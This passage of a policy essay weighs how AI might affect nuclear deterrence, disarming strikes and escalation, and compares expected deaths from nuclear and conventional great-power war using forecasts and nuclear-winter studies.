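Three weeks later, Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear forces. In Operation Spider's Web, it hid more than a hundred drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian air bases and used them against bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia had been using such bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed around ten. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* notes that Russia had long warned that such an attack could provoke a nuclear response, and treats the operation as a sign that nuclear deterrence is failing.

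That conclusion is too broad. Russia's threats did not protect its bombers, but it kept its missile submarines and hundreds of land-based missiles, so it could still have retaliated against a nuclear attack. It might have reacted very differently to losing those too. Its nuclear weapons have also probably helped keep NATO troops out of the war. And because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, the case is only a loose test of a paradox about two nuclear powers.

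These conflicts suggest that a country can attack a nuclear power in limited ways without provoking a nuclear response, but they don't show where the limit is. Cheap drones will let governments test it more often.

### When conventional weapons hit nuclear forces

Ukraine chose its targets deliberately, but a country can also damage nuclear forces without meaning to. For example, China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If the United States bombed DF-26 launchers to protect its aircraft carriers, Chinese leaders might think the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear arsenal.

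A similar danger exists at sea, where a navy hunting for conventionally armed submarines may find one with nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo, but another officer talked him out of it. An underwater drone that had lost contact with its operators could attack a nuclear-armed submarine with a live torpedo before anyone knew what the submarine carried.

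Warning and command systems are also tempting targets because many serve both conventional and nuclear war. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian radar at Armavir used to detect nuclear missiles. American early-warning satellites also detect conventional missile launches, so an enemy in a conventional war would have good reason to attack them. Horowitz, who doubts many claims that AI makes nuclear war more likely, accepts that shared command systems could put nuclear forces at risk in a purely conventional war.

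AI works better with data from many sources, which gives armed forces a reason to share more between their nuclear and conventional forces. The Arms Control Association's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* reports that senior military leaders have called for "seamless integration" of nuclear and conventional command and control. Keeping the two systems separate would cost more, but a rival could then attack the conventional one without appearing to attack the nuclear one.

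### Hackers in nuclear command systems

A hacker inside a nuclear command network might block a launch order or create a false warning of attack. Rendall and colleagues note that AI could pose new threats to these networks but could also help defend them.

Fearon's main remedy is to disconnect nuclear systems from outside networks much more thoroughly than countries do now. For orders that must still travel by radio, he suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. These tables look more valuable now that AI has found weaknesses in cryptography, because the security of random codes used only once does not depend on a calculation being hard. He adds that an attack on communications would disable a country's weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were restored.

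Disconnecting a network from the internet does not make it completely safe. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges through their isolated controls, probably after someone carried it in on a portable drive. But Stuxnet could do its damage over months, whereas a hacker supporting a nuclear strike would have to disable almost everything at once. Some weapons can also be used even if communications fail. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed.

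Hacking is therefore a poor way to disarm a nuclear power, but it could help start a nuclear war by mistake. A government that found hackers in its command network during a crisis might think their spying was the start of an attack. Hacking could also make the attacker bolder, as in the wargame by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer.

### Why finding every weapon is so hard

To disarm a large nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time. Fearon argues that this would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together in advance. Even with superb AI, the attacker could not reliably estimate its chance of success.

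If an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a 60% chance of destroying all ten. The chances might not be independent, since a sensor that found one submarine would probably find others of the same design. But an unnoticed flaw in that sensor could also let several escape.

Edward Geist thinks no computer could fuse sensor data reliably enough for such a strike, especially against decoys. But according to the Arms Control Association, Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control official, thinks sensors and data analysis are already making mobile missiles and submarines vulnerable.

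Horowitz points out that an attacker who knew where every launcher was would still have to hit them before they moved. Suppose a launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. The launcher could then be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it started, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the missile took 10 minutes, the area would shrink to about 140 square kilometres. Faster missiles would therefore help the attacker a lot, as would satellites that could track the launcher continuously and redirect the missile in flight.

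Submarines are harder to follow because underwater drones carry little power and radio barely works in seawater. Some countries' submarines have to use narrow passages, but Horowitz thinks that monitoring even those would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI. If submarines could be tracked throughout the oceans, countries could keep their missile submarines in large lakes. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States could use Lake Superior and Russia could use Lake Baikal.

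Experts have disagreed for years about whether AI could make a non-nuclear war turn nuclear more easily. For *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), RAND brought together specialists in AI and nuclear security. One group, mostly nuclear experts, concluded that AI could let a state track and target its rival's forces. Another, which included a prominent expert on AI-generated fakes, thought the rival could always fool the AI.

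### The case that AI could disarm a nuclear power

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would probably give its owner a decisive advantage even over a nuclear power. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, and mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear weapons in enemy territory. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe AI that detects submarines, locates mobile launchers and intercepts any missiles that survive. They warn that such advances could tempt governments into preventive action.

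Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes a more detailed case. He thinks disarming strikes have been impractical because of their cost, not because of physics, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper. He lists six things an attacker must do:

| Requirement | How faster research might help | What would still be difficult |
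|---|---|---|
| Strike before the rival can launch on warning | Missiles that cover 2,000 km in ten minutes | Submarines could retaliate later |
| Sink the submarines | Satellites that detect wakes, and drones that follow | Weather, deep water and poor communications |
| Destroy mobile launchers | Satellite radar that tracks them | Movement and decoys |
| Destroy missile silos | More accurate missiles | The silos may already have fired |
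| Stop surviving missiles | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit | Bombs can also arrive by ship or truck |
| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Precise, smaller warheads that kill fewer people | Leaders would have to trust an untested plan |

His main argument is that AI could reverse the offence-defence balance between missiles and interceptors. If a missile costs $1 million, cutting the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000 would make defence cheaper than attack. But an interceptor in low orbit spends most of its time too far from any one launch site to stop a missile. If only one in 50 were close enough at launch, the cost per usable interceptor would be $5 million, and the missile would again be cheaper.

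Physics also limits some of the proposed sensors. Pimpale writes that satellite lasers can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface. Even in the clearest ocean water, blue light loses about 2% of its strength with each metre, so only about one part in 3,000 would remain after travelling 200 metres down and back. In coastal water that absorbs 10% per metre, the remaining share would be less than a billionth of a billionth. AI could improve the analysis of a faint signal, but it could not recover the light lost in the water.

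Cheaper equipment would also not solve the problem, raised by Fearon, that nobody could test the whole attack. An attacker could practise on its own submarines, but that would not show how well the method worked on another country's. With so many cities at stake, a leader would need to be very confident before trying it.

Fearon's argument is less convincing about timing, because his countermeasures help only if they are ready soon enough. Generous and colleagues warn that countries modify their strategic weapons so slowly that a rival with much faster research might keep finding new ways to defeat those weapons. Decoys and better hiding places could be ready within months, but a new class of submarine, Pruet and colleagues' example, takes decades.

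A disarming strike therefore looks most plausible against a country with a small arsenal and slow research. That makes North Korea, Fearon's example of a country that nuclear weapons protect, one of the more vulnerable cases. It has far fewer weapons than Russia and much less land to hide them in. But a single surviving warhead could destroy a large part of a city, and Seoul is within range of North Korea's conventional weapons.

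### Danger from a false belief

Mueller's warning about false beliefs applies here, because a country may fear that its rival can disarm it even when the rival can't. Geist and Lohn add that a tracking system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that already does. This is probably because the country being tracked can still use its weapons and has a strong motive to do so before the system improves.

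Fearon accepts part of this. He doubts that many leaders would plan a surprise nuclear attack even if AI made one more likely to succeed. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. Rendall and colleagues agree that even unjustified fears could make governments "quick on the trigger".

One response to such fears is to launch on warning, before incoming missiles arrive. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly indicated an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned and did not report an attack to his superiors.

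Most alarms from an accurate warning system can be false because real attacks are rare. Suppose a system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of days without one. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack on each day of a crisis, only about one alarm in eleven will be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about half of all alarms would still be false. Real systems do much better because they combine several kinds of sensor, but a government that expects to lose its weapons within minutes has less time to check whether an alarm is real.

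Horowitz expects countries that are confident they could retaliate to take fewer risks with AI than countries that are not. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a nuclear warhead, is an example of what a less confident country may build. Geist and Lohn attribute it to Russian concern about American missile defences and precision weapons. The drone would cross the ocean to attack the American coast, and there would be little chance to contact it on the way. Russia would gain a more secure way to retaliate but have less control over the weapon.

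Governments could try to prevent such fears by agreeing to limit interceptors or tracking satellites. Pimpale doubts that the country with better AI would accept limits that mainly helped its rival. That country might accept them if it feared a nervous rival more than it valued the ability to launch a first strike it would probably never attempt. Simple reassurance would be less effective, because a country that could not find its rival's submarines would struggle to prove this without revealing how its sensors worked.

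## How does the danger compare with that of nuclear war?

A non-nuclear war between great powers could kill tens of millions of people. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, put the deaths in the Second World War at about 80 million, and the two atomic bombs caused less than 0.5% of them. Four measures help compare such a war with a nuclear one: the chance of each in a given year, the probable death toll, the worst case, and the lasting damage to civilisation.

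### Deaths in past wars

| War | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|
| First World War, 1914–18 | 15–20 million |
| Second World War, 1939–45 | 80 million |
| Korea, 1950–53 | 2–3 million |
| Congo, 1998–2003 | Up to 5 million, though researchers dispute this |
| Tigray (Ethiopia), 2020–22 | 300,000–600,000 |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | Several hundred thousand |

No war since 1945 has killed a tenth as many people as the Second World War. That war killed about 3.5% of the people then alive, and the same share today would be nearly 300 million.

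These totals are a poor guide to how many people better weapons would kill. Many victims of the Second World War died in massacres, famines and epidemics, so the toll depended on governments' aims and the length of the war as well as on weapons. Most of the deaths in the Congo war, which was fought with fairly simple equipment, came from hunger and disease.

### Deaths in a nuclear war

A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people within a week, leaving almost no time to surrender or evacuate. It might then kill many more through famine. Soot from burning cities could stay in the air for years if it rose above the weather, where rain would not wash it out. The soot would block sunlight and cool the ground, and harvests would fail in countries far from the war.

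In 2022 Xia and colleagues combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war. In their scenarios, all the warheads hit cities and industrial areas.

| War | Warheads | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | Deaths from famine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, small | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, medium | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
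| India and Pakistan, large | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column counts people who would starve by the end of the second year if international food trade stopped, people ate half of the grain now fed to livestock, and each country shared out its food to keep as many people alive as possible. Three or four years after the largest war, the world's crops would provide about 90% fewer calories. Australia could still feed itself, mostly on wheat, so even this war would not necessarily kill everyone.

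In the smallest war, crop production falls by only 7%. Xia and colleagues found that the world would still have enough food if countries shared it evenly, so most of the 255 million deaths would result from the end of trade. There would be enough food even after the 500-warhead war if people also stopped feeding crops to animals and wasted nothing.

*Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) cites research by Rivers and colleagues suggesting that continued trade and rapid changes in food production could prevent many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths. People could move crops to warmer places, farm seaweed and grow protein in bioreactors. But countries would have to cooperate just after a nuclear war, and Jehn points out that export bans threatened food supplies even in the far milder rice crisis of 2007–2008.

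### Would the soot rise high enough?

Researchers disagree most about how much soot the fires would send into the upper atmosphere, and much less about how that soot would affect the climate. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the 100-warhead war between India and Pakistan in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). Their fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain soon removed it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they instead put five million tonnes of soot directly into the upper atmosphere, they got about the same cooling as earlier studies.

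Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and other critics objected that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, had ended the fire simulation too soon, and had left out the heat that clouds release as they form, which helps smoke rise. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos team defended its wind speeds and ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel, but accepted that the effect of clouds needed more study. Tarshish and Romps later found that moisture could lift the smoke much higher.

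Whether a nuclear war would cool the climate could depend on how much fuel its fires burned. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) found no global cooling if the fires burned 10 kilograms of material per square metre. At 160 kilograms, with 100 fires like the large urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and blocked sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier studies. Nobody knows which fuel figure better fits modern cities, and Jehn writes that existing estimates range from nuclear winter being impossible to its being guaranteed.

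Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that university scientists have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has shaped their judgement. This may be partly true, but Wagman's team worked at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, and found that either result was possible. Jehn's complaint is easier to act on. Outsiders can't repeat the Los Alamos calculation because they can't easily get the data and code.

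Other climate models support the view that soot would cool the planet if enough of it got high enough. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, used a Canadian model not previously applied to nuclear war. With 24 million tonnes of soot, the simulated world was still about 0.6°C cooler 6 to 15 years later, but with half as much it was less than 0.2°C cooler. Small errors in the amount of soot could therefore matter a lot. They also note that most studies of a full-scale war assume 150 million tonnes, although a 1990 estimate ranged from 20 to 290 million.

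The war might be smaller than Xia and colleagues assumed. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) considers countries more likely to use about half of their warheads than all of them. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia and colleagues' largest. It also recommends studying attacks on a mixture of cities and other targets.

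The figure of five billion famine deaths therefore depends on a very large war against cities, a lot of soot, no trade and little adaptation. It is a plausible worst case but a poor central estimate. The number of direct deaths is less uncertain, though it also depends heavily on how many cities the two sides attack.

### How likely are these wars?

The table gives the median forecasts from several expert surveys that Williams and colleagues collected or conducted, and two from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. The last column shows each forecast spread evenly over its period.

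| Date and forecasters | Event | Chance | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.7% |
| 2005, 79 security experts | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2022, 12 experts | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| 2022, 88 superforecasters | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 2024, 110 experts | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million people before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
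| 2024, 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% | 0.05% |
| 2024, Metaculus | Third world war by 2050 | 20% | 0.9% |
| 2024, Metaculus | War between the United States and China by 2035 | 10% | 1% |

The Metaculus figures, which come from the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024), include both nuclear and non-nuclear wars. One member guessed that a war between the United States and China, or between Russia and NATO, would have about a 50% chance of killing at least 10 million people.

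More recent opinion is gloomier. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 447 experts conducted in late 2025 for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. More than 40% expected a world war within ten years, and 22% expected a state or terrorist group to use nuclear weapons. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. For example, if 40% of the experts thought a world war had a 55% chance and the rest gave it 5%, their average forecast would be 25%.

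In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of a catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's potential, such as extinction. He put the chance that nuclear war would cause one within a century at about 1 in 1,000. But he thought the possibility of great-power war added more than one percentage point to the total risk, over ten times as much as nuclear war, partly because such a war could lead countries to develop and use even worse weapons.

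All these forecasts have a weak basis. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, but this could be partly luck, like the absence of another world war. Even if the chance of nuclear use were 1% a year, there would be a 44% chance of going 81 years without it. This record also cannot show whether the experts of 2005 were wrong, because their forecast gave an 80% chance of no attack.

Forecasters also contradict one another. The 2022 superforecasters gave a higher chance that nuclear weapons would kill about 800 million people than the 2024 superforecasters gave that they would kill 10 million. The 2022 question covered about eight more years, but the chance per year was still slightly higher, for a war about 80 times as deadly. Four Samotsvety forecasters gave chances of a third world war ranging from 10% to 40%. These questions were mostly about the world as it is, so the forecasts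 may be a poor guide to a decade in which AI greatly speeds up weapons research. Williams and colleagues did ask about one relevant change, missile submarines becoming easier to detect, and it did not alter the median forecast.

### An example with invented numbers

Expected deaths combine how likely a war is with how many people it would kill. They are an average over many possible futures, and in most years the actual number would be zero. For a war between great powers, the expected deaths per year are

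$$E = p\,(D_c + q\,D_n)$$

where $p$ is the yearly chance of war, $D_c$ is the number of people killed by conventional means, $q$ is the chance that the war turns nuclear, and $D_n$ is the number of extra deaths if it does.

Suppose that a war has a 0.5% chance of starting each year and would kill 10 million people with conventional weapons. That gives 50,000 expected deaths a year. If the war also has a 10% chance of turning nuclear and killing another 500 million people, that adds 250,000 expected deaths a year. These figures are invented, but the 0.05% yearly chance of nuclear war they imply happens to match the 2024 superforecasters' estimate.

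| Case | Expected conventional deaths per year | Expected nuclear deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| War twice as likely, nuclear use half as likely | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Conventional fighting kills 50 million | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| One nuclear war in ten also starves 5 billion | 50,000 | 500,000 |

The second case is relevant to AI because cheaper or less risky conventional weapons might make wars more common while making each less likely to turn nuclear. Doubling $p$ and halving $q$ leaves the chance of nuclear war unchanged, so expected nuclear deaths stay at 250,000. But expected conventional deaths double to 100,000, an increase that a government looking only at the nuclear risk would miss.

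The third case shows that, with these figures, conventional war would have to kill 50 million people to match the nuclear danger. That is fewer than died in the Second World War. If only one great-power war in fifty turned nuclear, 10 million deaths would be enough. The comparison therefore depends as much on the chance of escalation as on the destructive power of the weapons.

The fourth case shows why the argument about soot matters even to people who doubt nuclear winter would happen. A one-in-ten chance of a famine that kills five billion people adds as many expected deaths as everything else in a nuclear war.

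### Larger arsenals of every kind

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the destructive power of the world's explosives increased ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s. AI and robots could make another large increase affordable. They consider an economy that produces about 12 million nuclear warheads, a thousand times as many as exist today. They think today's arsenals would probably not cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but arsenals many times larger would be much more likely to.

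However, the main limit on arsenals now is how many warheads governments think they need, not industrial capacity. Governments have cut the world's stock from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 today, even though the world economy has more than doubled. They might want more if better missile defences appeared, since a country whose rival could stop 90% of its warheads would need ten times as many to do the same damage. Legal limits have also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, ended in February 2026.

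A thousand times as many warheads would kill less than a thousand times as many people. The largest war in Xia and colleagues' study uses almost 300 times as much explosive power as the smallest but causes only about 13 times as many direct deaths. The two wars have different targets, but the first warheads in any war against cities would probably hit the most crowded ones, and deaths cannot exceed the population.

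Conventional weapons are much further from that ceiling, so growth could increase their death toll by a larger factor. Suppose growth raised conventional deaths in the invented example tenfold, to 100 million, and nuclear deaths fourfold, to two billion. The expected toll would be 500,000 deaths a year from conventional fighting and a million from nuclear use. The expected nuclear toll would then be twice the conventional one, down from five times.

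Growth could also save lives. A richer world could store more food, build more greenhouses and bioreactors, and protect its power supplies better. According to Jehn's sources, the world now stores enough food for about nine months. If countries used some of their new wealth to store three years' supply, much of the famine in Xia and colleagues' scenarios might be prevented. But a government that felt threatened might spend the money on warheads first. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, although they also think some new technologies would protect people.

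### Lasting damage

Countries can recover from terrible conventional wars. Within about a decade of their defeat in 1945, West Germany and Japan were producing more than they had before the war. Hiroshima also grew back into a large city. But all three had outside help, much of it from the United States, whose economy the war had barely damaged.

A large nuclear war could destroy most of the economies that would otherwise help. Farmers would lose fertiliser and pesticides as well as sunlight, and Jehn cites a study suggesting that deeper frost would disrupt drinking water across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Researchers who simulated a small nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia found that the climate effects would last about six years, and that about 40% of the long-lived radioactive material would eventually land in the Southern Hemisphere, according to the University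 of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*.

A conventional war could do a different kind of lasting damage while killing far fewer people than a nuclear war. If one government won decisively and had an automated army that never disobeyed, it might stay in power for a very long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss this danger mostly in connection with coups and dictatorships, but conquest could lead to the same result. The number of deaths would be a bad measure of this loss, which could be severe even if the war was short.

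### The case for ranking nuclear war first

Nuclear weapons already exist in large numbers, and leaders could use many of them within an hour. Non-nuclear weapons that could do comparable harm mostly depend on inventions or factories that may never exist. In the hypothetical example, nuclear war accounts for most of the danger unless conventional fighting becomes several times deadlier or escalation to nuclear war becomes much rarer.

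Conventional war is dangerous partly because it can lead to nuclear war. The median respondent to Williams and colleagues' survey thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would make a nuclear catastrophe three times as likely. Tripling the experts' 5% estimate would put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2045 at 15%, so even a war that killed relatively few people at first would be alarming.

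This ranking doesn't mean that nuclear war accounts for most of the catastrophic risk. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters gave a 9% chance that some catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would do so. The experts gave 20% and 8%. These are medians from separate questions, so subtracting one from the other gives only a rough figure, but both groups evidently thought that other causes, including AI and disease, together mattered at least as much as nuclear weapons.

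### The case that other dangers could rival it

Non-nuclear weapons could matter more if many more people were able or willing to use them. According to the editors' introduction to Kreps and colleagues' volume, Fearon worries less about AI upsetting nuclear deterrence between great powers than about individuals and small groups gaining weapons of mass destruction.

Some older estimates also support this view. At a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risks, participants' median estimate was a 10% chance that nuclear wars would kill a billion people by 2100, and a 30% chance that wars of all kinds would. Ord put the risk of permanent catastrophe from engineered diseases at about 1 in 30 over a century, more than 30 times his figure for nuclear war. These are all informed guesses, and Ord's figure for engineered diseases includes accidents and terrorism as well as war.

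Biological weapons could most plausibly rival nuclear war, because a disease could keep spreading after the attack. Drone swarms could also become a plausible rival if production grew far beyond today's level. Ordinary conventional fighting is a less plausible rival, although the Second World War shows that it could kill as many people as the nuclear part of the example. Cyber attacks are even less likely to kill that many people directly, and matter more because they could start a larger war.

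Nuclear use should rank as the greatest danger in wars between great powers for now. The ranking is much less certain outside those wars, where cheaper biological weapons could become the greater danger within a few years if defences do not keep up.

Preventing great-power war would reduce expected deaths from both nuclear and non-nuclear warfare, since halving $p$ halves the whole sum. Safeguards against accidental launches would reduce only the nuclear deaths. In Williams and colleagues' survey, the median expert thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by a quarter. The network might also help leaders stop a conventional war, but the median expert gave only a 15% chance that governments would build it.
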